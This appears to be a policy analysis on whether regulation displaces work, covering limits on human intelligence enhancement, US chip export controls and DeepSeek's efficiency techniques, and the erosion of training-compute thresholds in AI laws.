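Commercial returns explain much of AI's later growth. AI earned money from translation, advertising and speech recognition long before it could rival a human researcher. A company that wants software written this month gains nothing from a child born next year with enhanced intelligence, even if the law allows the enhancement. Limits on one technology induce the most innovation in its close substitutes, but for nearly all of AI's customers, altering humans is not a substitute for AI.

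Researchers can't easily switch between human biology and AI. Stem cell scientists who lost federal money could keep using their skills with other funders or foreign partners, but moving into machine learning would have meant starting again. A few biologists have made that move, but high pay in AI also attracts people from lightly regulated fields, so regulation may not be the reason.

TsviBT's account suggests that some of the displacement went the other way. The *FAQ* attributes the lack of money and talent in human intelligence amplification to the belief that AI is coming soon. According to the *FAQ*, the legal obstacles should be manageable once the component technologies have proved safe. TsviBT also moved from the open field into the restricted one, leaving AI alignment for reprogenetics.

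Other people who favour the biological route do mention the law as one obstacle among several. *Smarter humans, not artificial intellegence* lists illegality alongside ignorance of the relevant genes and the lack of good editing tools. Public disapproval might also make it hard for a politician to fund research on raising human intelligence, even if no rule forbade it. TsviBT roughly estimates that 30 percent of people support using reprogenetics to raise intelligence, compared with 45 percent for preventing disease.

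The lack of AI rules probably sped up AI development. If each new model had needed years of trials before release, as a drug does, progress would have been slower. But this would be just as true if anyone could legally edit an embryo, and nothing in the history of either field shows that the limits on biology added much to AI's growth.

### Selection in place of editing

Uneven rules within biology are a smaller and more plausible example. American law blocks pregnancies with edited embryos, but parents can pay to choose between unedited ones. SHINE's *Embryo genetic screening is commercial, and for the rich* contrasts this with China's rules, which allow clinics to test embryos for serious hereditary diseases and chromosome abnormalities but not to rank them by intelligence.

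In late 2025 the American company Nucleus advertised its embryo screening on the New York subway with slogans such as "IQ is 50% genetic" (Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?*). Even if that is right, a clinic can use only the genetic differences that its score captures. In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for IQ, and the company said it would appeal (The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). In December Nucleus was still offering predictions about intelligence, along with screening for about 2,000 diseases (CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*).

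Nucleus Genomics' model projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo would be only about 7 points above the average one, which is the fairer comparison for parents who would otherwise have picked at random. For the gap to average 14.3 points, the genetic score would have to explain about 19 percent of the variation in IQ. There is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a clinic uses it (opinion piece in Live Science, 2026).

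Editing is much less advanced as a business. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced Manhattan Project, the first company to say publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Some observers expected the Trump administration to relax the rules (NPR, 2025). The company, also known as Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started Origin Genomics (Undark, 2026). The law had not changed by September 2026, when Stein reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) that Origin thought it might be time to reconsider.

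Some of these companies are looking for ways around the ban. Preventive, another start-up, has been seeking sites abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some seriously ill patients use treatments that the FDA has not approved. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, from the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, calls this an "end-run" around federal law. Laws written for dying patients probably would not cover an embryo. Both companies say they want to prevent disease, so even a successful move would not relocate an effort to raise intelligence.

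The growth of embryo selection does not show that the ban on editing caused it. Clinics already tested IVF embryos for diseases and had to choose among them anyway, so adding a polygenic score was a small step. Editing for intelligence would require changing a great many genes, which nobody can yet do safely. The ban has stopped few such projects because few were possible, much as the 14-day limit stopped no experiments while embryos could not survive that long in a dish. As editing improves, the ban could block more projects, and parents who wanted an edited child might then settle for a selected one.

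The relative risk, q, of that substitution depends on why someone objects to editing. Selection does not alter DNA, so q is close to zero for someone who fears new mutations that later generations would inherit. If the objection is to parents choosing a child's intelligence, it applies equally to selection, which is already on the market.

### What would show that the rules mattered

On present evidence, the asymmetry Moreno described is at most a minor cause of AI's growth. It could have influenced a small group of donors and researchers who cared about greater intelligence itself and would have accepted either route. Their records would be the best evidence of why donors turned down biological projects. The rules played a part if donors thought the law might block those projects, but if they declined because AI would arrive first, as TsviBT believes, then AI itself displaced the biological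 work.

Analysts could run a broader test by using career histories to compare scientists who worked on human embryo editing with plant geneticists, who have similar skills but whom the rider did not affect. If 6 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second moved into AI in the ten years after 2015, the rider could explain about one percentage point of the first group's moves, and AI's general appeal would explain the other five.

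If a country legalised edited pregnancies, that would further test the displacement claim. If the claim is right, some people and money there would move from AI to biology. If the new clinics instead drew their staff from fertility medicine and their money from biotechnology investors, the two fields were never competing for the same resources.

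## Do export controls on AI chips speed up the methods that need fewer chips?

Limits on altering humans probably did little to advance AI, because few people or companies could replace that work with AI. US export controls on chips are a more direct test of whether restrictions shift work to other methods. AI developers who can't buy enough chips have a reason to invent methods that use fewer. Those methods may help everyone, including developers whom the US never restricted.

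### What the controls restrict

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and some uses in supercomputers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them a year later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a steady expansion since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

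| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | The controls now also cover slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China, such as the H800 |
| December 2024 | The US adds limits on chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declines to enforce |
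| January 2026 | Exporters can seek case-by-case approval to sell China the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip |
| November 2026 | The controls reach data centres abroad that rent computing to Chinese companies |

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, a company may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

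The November rule applies when an exporter knows its chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 points each. Exporters also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS wants to stop companies from getting around the older restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026).

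The Chinese government now causes some of the country's chip shortage. The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, and Nvidia had no plans to send more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Chinese efficiency gains in late 2026 may therefore partly reflect China's own restrictions as well as American export controls.

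### How Chinese developers responded

Chinese developers have designed models that need less computing, bought Chinese chips and rented American chips abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes one supplier, Singapore's Megaspeed, which sells Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

Renting allows almost everything the controls were meant to stop, because the company can train the same model on the same chips. For someone worried about Chinese AI, the relative risk, q, is therefore close to 1, though it may be slightly lower because the US government can cut off a data centre outside China more easily than one inside it. A company that can rent restricted chips also has less reason to learn to do without them.

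Some companies may have obtained restricted chips. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese news report that large technology firms were increasingly buying controlled Nvidia B300s directly. If those purchases broke the rules, they were evasion and call for better enforcement, whereas a shift to routes the rules don't cover calls for a different rule.

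Of the responses to export controls, developing Chinese chips would be the hardest for the US to reverse, because the factories, software and trained engineers would remain even if it lifted every control.

### DeepSeek under the 2022 limit

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of innovation under scarcity. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about 57 days, a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $5.576 million.

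That figure covers only the final training, not earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek probably also had access to far more chips than it used for V3. High-Flyer had stockpiled 10,000 older A100s, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* quotes an analyst's guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's newer Hopper generation.

Nvidia made the H800 for China by modifying its H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second "for regulatory compliance". Nvidia also slowed a high-precision kind of arithmetic that AI training rarely needs, but the two chips were otherwise similar. The 2022 rule therefore limited communication between chips more than it limited computing.

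DeepSeek's engineers adapted to the slowed link between chips. During training, they avoided splitting each layer's calculations across chips, which would have required constant traffic over that link. They also wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets chips work on one batch of data while another is in transit.

A third change used V3's design to reduce traffic between servers. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts, called experts, of which only a few process each token (a word or piece of a word). It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, for any one token. In the setup Zhao and colleagues describe, 256 experts are spread over eight servers and each token goes to eight experts, which could all be on different servers. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, which cuts that traffic by up to half.

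The controls also seem to have limited the size of the cluster. Its network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had "never been the problem" and that the bans on advanced chips were. According to an unconfirmed transcript of a 2026 investor meeting, he said that American companies don't develop the ability to cut costs "because they don't have to do it" (Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*). This fits the theory of induced innovation, but Liang was speaking to investors and had a reason to present a shortage as a strength.

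Outside analysts have drawn similar conclusions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings commentary arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats DeepSeek's models as evidence that China can innovate under constraint.

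### Which techniques did the controls cause?

The argument is stronger for some of DeepSeek's techniques than for others.

| Technique | What it saves | Reason to credit or doubt the controls |
|---|---|---|
| DualPipe, and not splitting layers across chips | Time lost to traffic between chips | Nvidia had slowed the link to comply with the controls |
| Limiting each token to four servers | Traffic between servers | Unrestricted clusters have the same bottleneck |
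| Mixture of experts | Computing | Google had published such a design before the controls |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | Memory and computing | Nvidia's own software already supported it |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when the model runs | It began as one researcher's idea |

The limit of four servers would help on an H100 too, although it looks like a response to the H800. Each chip's link inside an H800 server is about four times as fast as its connection to other servers. For an H100, the ratio would be about nine, so a company not bound by the export controls would have even more reason to keep traffic inside the server.

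Multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about the text it is processing. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta. Liang said in the 2024 interview that a young researcher thought of designing an alternative to attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, after studying how it had evolved. A team then spent months making it work. A chip shortage may have made DeepSeek more willing to spend those months, but nothing in Liang's account suggests that it prompted the idea.

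Scarcity also can't explain why DeepSeek stood out in China. Its rivals there faced the same controls, but most of them had copied Llama's design, according to Liang's interviewer. Liang thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people to innovate.

### Did restricted companies improve faster than others?

AI methods have become more efficient everywhere. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the computing. A cheap Chinese model is therefore not enough to show that export controls sped up these gains. That would require evidence that restricted companies improved faster than unrestricted ones.

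V3 passes a crude version of this test. Training it took about 250 billion operations per token, while Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, took 2,448 billion. V3 performed at least as well with about a tenth of the computing per token. Five months of progress at sixfold a year would explain a factor of only

6^(5/12) ≈ 2.1.

But Llama is easy to beat on this measure because its design is "dense", meaning every parameter processes every token. An American mixture-of-experts model would be a fairer comparison, but the leading American companies do not publish the figures.

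Liang's estimates allow another rough check. In 2024 he said that the best Chinese methods needed about four times as much computing as the best in the world. He attributed half of the problem to model design and training and the other half to the use of data. Two years later, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing, according to minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

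Most of that twentyfold saving could come from DeepSeek training its models later. If it is matching models that American companies trained 12 to 18 months earlier, sixfold annual progress alone would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 6 to 15. That would leave DeepSeek with an advantage of roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times. If it moved from a fourfold disadvantage to even a small advantage in two years, it still improved faster than its unrestricted rivals.

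That doesn't prove that the controls were the cause. Both estimates are Liang's, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. A company that starts behind can also improve quickly by adopting methods that the leaders have already shown to work. The best comparison would be with a company such as France's Mistral, which also started behind and had less money than the leaders but faced no limits on which chips it could buy. If DeepSeek's efficiency grew faster than Mistral's, chip scarcity would be a more convincing explanation.

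### The gap in 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes further work on saving memory and communication, including two kinds of compressed attention and training that prepares the model for 4-bit numbers. V4's developers put it three to six months behind the best models, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that the gap felt larger. The July investor minutes record a gap of 12 to 18 months and a goal of reducing it to three to six. These estimates may differ because they measure different things. A model can come close to its rivals on published tests and still be much less useful, and American companies may have stronger unreleased models.

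Chinese computing capacity is hard to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its database covers only 10 to 20 percent of it, and suggests that American restrictions may have made Chinese owners more secretive. According to the minutes, DeepSeek's own computing capacity was equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would amount to about 30 times that number. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November.

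Liang reportedly attributed all of the differences between Chinese and American AI to computing resources. But according to the transcript of the meeting, Liang said that DeepSeek trails in high-quality data labelled by people, and that the main obstacle is time, not money or chips, because American companies started earlier. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread online.

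Evidence on Chinese chips is also mixed. When the first H200s arrived in August, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that they had come too late because domestic chips already dominated the market. According to the minutes, Huawei's newest system is comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and the main constraint is how many Huawei can make. American limits on chipmaking tools may be part of the reason, and if so, they are helping to prevent Chinese chips from fully replacing American ones.

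Running a model on Chinese chips is also easier than training one on them. Huawei said its processors helped train V4, but Quartz (2026) reported that no outsider knew how large their role was. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats whether that is technically plausible as an open question. An independent count of the advanced chips Chinese factories make each year would be more informative than any of these claims.

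### Slowing the target

The controls may have both slowed Chinese AI and improved methods that then spread to everyone. These are separate effects, though people often merge them.

DeepSeek's small cluster and Liang's complaints suggest that the controls slowed the company. Liang reportedly said that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that size even if it spent all its new funding on computing. But the problem he described is partly a shortage of money, which would remain if the US lifted the controls.

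*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target. They showed no sign of replacing the lost business at home or in friendly countries. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell.

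This supports the view that restrictions deter more activity than they formally cover, but it doesn't show how well the Chinese customers coped, which matters most for displacement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites two studies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that bear on the longer term. One found no harm to innovation across 30 firms. The other warned that Chinese companies were designing products without American parts, which could make the controls less effective over time.

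### Improving methods for everyone

DeepSeek has published its methods and released some of the software it wrote for the H800, including its tools for 8-bit arithmetic and for communication between the "expert" subnetworks in a model. American companies can use both the methods and the software. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, a Chinese company with 20,000 chips can do what previously took 40,000, and an American company with 400,000 can do what took 800,000. The American company still has 20 times as much effective computing, and its absolute lead has doubled.

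Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the controls are for. If the US wants only to stay ahead, it loses little when an efficient method spreads, and may gain. If it wants to limit how many people can build a dangerous model, the same method does harm by putting such a model within reach of smaller companies everywhere. The method also weakens any law triggered by the amount of computing power used. Someone with the second aim should give published efficiency gains a much higher q than someone with the first.

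China may soon add to the incentive to publish. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps.

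A Chinese company that expects to need a licence could therefore publish its technology before the final list takes effect. Companies that profit from secrecy would have little reason to do this, since their competitors would get the technology too. But it would suit a company like DeepSeek, which already releases its models and whose founder says it loses nothing by publishing. One stated aim of the Chinese proposal is to prevent misuse. But the rule could increase that risk if the exemption leads companies to publish dangerous technology they would otherwise have kept secret, because nobody can withdraw a model or method once it is public.

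The American rule of November 2026 gives researchers a chance to test whether a shortage of chips speeds up the invention of more efficient methods. If BIS refuses most of the new licences, Chinese companies that relied on rented chips will lose much of their computing, while those that own their chips will lose little. If shortages speed up invention, the companies that rented should reduce the computing they need for a given result faster than similar companies that did not rent. If both groups improve at the same rate, and no faster than unrestricted companies elsewhere, the controls probably add little to progress that would happen anyway.

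## How far can AI developers do without a regulated input? Training-compute thresholds

Methods that let a company like DeepSeek train on fewer chips also weaken laws that use computing power to decide which models to cover. A developer who gets the same result with less computing power can fall outside these input-based rules, even without trying to.

### Why laws count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP. For most language models it is roughly

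training compute = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total was about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Lawmakers chose training compute because larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that most efforts to regulate the most advanced models assume this will continue, and in particular that progress comes from more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Compute is also a practical trigger for rules because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't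 afford such large runs.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the company must assess and reduce it | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Companies must publish safety information and report serious incidents, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
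| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California | Enacted, and due to apply from January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Companies had to report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed treaty from MIRI's governance team | 10^24 | Training above the line would be illegal | Proposal only |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may soon require more than disclosure. In November 2026 it published its next steps towards mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

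None of the laws now in force forbids companies from training large models. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's law mostly relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, partly so that policymakers can learn what the risks are. Such a law stops very little work, so it can shift little work onto less regulated methods.

Developers also have a much stronger incentive to save computing than to avoid a disclosure law. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A technique that halves the computing needed saves about $70 million, whatever the law requires.

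Erosion, the loss of coverage as technology changes, therefore matters more for these thresholds than the displacement rate, d. A company that adopts a cheaper method to save money has not displaced any work in the sense used so far, but the threshold still stops covering its model if total training compute falls below it.

### Running a model for longer

Developers can improve a model's answers by using more inference compute, the computing a trained model uses when it runs. In late 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, which works through a chain of intermediate steps before answering. On some science and mathematics tests, a model without this ability would have needed about ten times as much training compute to do as well, so a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match a non-reasoning model trained with 10^26.

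The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference could undermine training thresholds in two ways. A developer can run a finished model for longer on each problem, or use the better answers this produces to train another model. In his summary in GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord describes the first as a potential threat to these thresholds. The effects of the second are less clear, and range from a revival of pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

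*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026), written as part of a fellowship at MIRI, tested both arguments against public data. For the first, it used four benchmarks covering graduate-level science, competition mathematics, very hard exam questions and reasoning over long documents. It grouped results by the number of tokens the models produced and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with token use, but the gains shrank and eventually stopped. This happened with models from every half-year examined, although newer models' scores usually levelled off at higher token counts.

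Models with more training compute also scored higher at every inference budget. To answer 70 percent of the science questions correctly, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. From this, Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model trained with one order of magnitude less compute needs about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or about 25 times as much, to match the same performance.

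The token counts don't support that figure. Their ratio is

1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4,

which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate by the researchers Villalobos and Atkinson, who put the cost at one to two orders.

Even 14 may be too high, because it counts tokens, and a larger model uses more compute for each token. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, a well-known way to divide training compute between model size and data, a model with ten times the training compute has about √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters. Each of its tokens then takes about 3.2 times as much compute, so the smaller model would need only 14.4 / 3.2 ≈ 4.5 times as much inference compute to match it. This figure is rough because developers often depart from the Chinchilla rule, but it shows that the substitution could require much less than 25 times as much inference compute. Ruiloba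 Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure.

Whether the substitution makes sense also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute and running it takes 1 unit a day. A model trained with a tenth of the compute takes 10 units to train but, at the ratio of 14, takes 14 units a day to run. The extra running compute uses up the 90 units saved on training in about a week. A company with millions of customers will therefore usually prefer to train more. Someone who needs only a few very good answers might prefer to train less. This is a problem for a threshold meant to prevent catastrophes, because a malicious user may want only a few answers.

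Extra inference seems to be a worse substitute for training compute on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger of which took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on the harder tests, so the smaller one could not catch up on them just by running for longer.

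Inference substitutes for training least well on harder, longer-horizon tasks, where larger models gain more per token and smaller ones struggle. The analysis reports this difference in the same sentence that draws the opposite conclusion, that inference replaces training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks". The evidence comes from one pair of models, each tested at two levels of effort, so other pairs might show a different pattern.

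The wider data have two weaknesses that could make thresholds look more robust than they are. The data cover single runs of a model, so they don't show what happens when a user collects many answers and keeps the best. For most closed models, they also rely on outsiders' estimates of training compute, and Anthropic has since said that outside estimates for its models were too high. If some of the best models used less training compute than estimated, training compute matters less than the analysis suggests.

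Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Ord's first argument, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^27. Even if the ratio of 14.4 held across all three orders of magnitude, the model would need 14.4^3, or about 3,000, times as many tokens, and the gains would probably stop before that point. A gain equivalent to one order of magnitude is much more plausible, and the European and Californian thresholds are only that far apart.

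Developers moved towards inference because reasoning gave better results for the money, and probably not because of the laws. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) became important. The European and Californian duties did not yet apply then, and the American order was in force but only required companies to report.

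### Training on a model's own answers

Ord's second argument, which is harder to dismiss, concerns a method called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer lets a model work on a problem for a long time, so that it gives a better answer than it could give quickly, and then trains a new model to produce that answer with less work. The new model can then spend a long time on harder problems, and its answers become training material for the next one. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, improved in a similar way, by searching for better moves than its first choice and then learning to choose those moves immediately.

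If this works for general-purpose models, each new model could be better than the last without being larger. A threshold that counted only a model's own pretraining would then miss much of the compute used to improve it.

Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for such a loop are in place. Developers have been making models smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and training them on more data. The ratio of actual to recommended size has fallen by about 42 percent a year. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which makes it cheaper to produce training data with them. The cost of getting a given score on one broad set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. That estimate is very uncertain, since a weighted average gave a factor of 32,000, or 27 after Ruiloba Portilla removed one outlying group.

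These trends don't show that any company is running the loop. Cheap inference also helps a company serve paying customers, which would be reason enough to make models smaller. Public data can't show how much of its computing a company uses to produce training material for its next model.

Lawmakers can solve part of the problem by defining training broadly. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts computing used to generate synthetic data before a model's release, along with pretraining and later adjustments. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered some models made by distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

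A broad definition of training compute is harder to enforce. A company may generate data for several models at once, or reuse answers that an older model gave to customers. A regulator then has to decide how much of that compute to assign to the new model, and whether to count the compute that trained the older one. Counting all of it could eventually push ordinary models over the threshold, because many models learn partly from the outputs of others.

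### The same result with less computing

A company can also fall below a threshold by training more efficiently. At the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of ten in

ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years,

or about 15 months. A result that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need only 10^25. At threefold a year the fall would take about 25 months, and at tenfold it would take 12. A government that cut its threshold by a factor of ten would be buying about the same amount of time.

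Two similar models already fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. By the formula above, training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, which performed at least as well, took only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The chip shortage may have encouraged DeepSeek to make some of these compute savings, but there is no sign that European law did.

Efficiency gains may be smaller for developers with less compute. Davidson (2026) says in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts, the design V3 uses, saves only about 10 percent in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. An annual gain measured among the largest models may therefore overstate how quickly a small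 laboratory could reproduce their results. A low threshold would then lose effectiveness more slowly than the sixfold rate implies.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This casts doubt on the assumption that the most advanced developers will keep using the compute they save for larger training runs. If they did, a fixed threshold would be less of a problem, because it would miss older abilities but still cover the newest models, whose risks are least familiar. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still describes computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

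backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Anthropic therefore did not get below 10^26 merely by leaving out the later stages. But "most" allows for exceptions. One commenter on the post guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26.

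凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, relying on the 10^26 threshold alone has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

It is unlikely that Anthropic trained these models efficiently in order to escape regulation. Many of them used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, and a company that only wanted to avoid the threshold would have had no reason to stay so far below it. Since June, Anthropic has also recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which it thinks would affect it more than most of its rivals. Saving money and scarce chips would be reason enough to train efficiently.

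A regulator could check for avoidance more directly by looking at how much compute each training run used. If companies were cutting runs short because of the rule, unusually many would finish just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. Suppose earlier trends predict eight runs just below the threshold and seven just above, but the regulator finds 12 below and three above. The rule may then have led companies to cut about four runs short. Outsiders can't make this comparison, because developers usually keep their compute totals secret from competitors.

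Some critics think a lower threshold would cover too much. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a limit of 10^25 FLOP could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compared the limit with leading models, which he associated with roughly 10^27 FLOP. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed how far below that figure most of its own models were.

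Sacks's concern about smaller developers is still reasonable, though how much they would pay depends on how the rules define a large developer. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies can afford to cross any fixed threshold, so it can cover too many ordinary models. It can also miss the most efficient advanced models, whose training uses too little compute to reach it.

Erosion of a compute threshold matters more if crossing it is illegal. MIRI's governance team has proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval above 10^22, and ban post-training (further training after the main run) above 10^23. These rules would stop work that companies badly want to do, so developers would have a strong reason to look for substitutes. Displacement could then be large, unlike under a disclosure law.

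The LessWrong discussion raises this problem for "Plan A", an international agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Plan A would publish improvements in algorithms on the assumption that governments could monitor every computing cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous models need less computing power than expected, hidden projects become easier, and publishing better algorithms makes them easier still.

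A reply in the same discussion is less pessimistic. If the first version of Claude Fable took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, another developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. Those numbers are guesses, but 10^26 is 100 times MIRI's proposed limit. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the requirement would take about 31 months to fall to that limit. A treaty that halted most AI research would probably slow these efficiency gains. A rule requiring companies to publish their methods, however, would help any hidden project keep up.

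### Models that stay inside the company

If a law's duties begin at release, a company can also postpone them by keeping a powerful model for its own research.

California's law partly covers internal use. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model above the threshold, and large developers must also assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state's emergency services office. The EU's position is less clear. Its AI Act regulates companies that put models on the market, and the preamble exempts some purely internal uses. The preamble also states that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties, but it doesn't explain how this applies to a model that never reaches the market.

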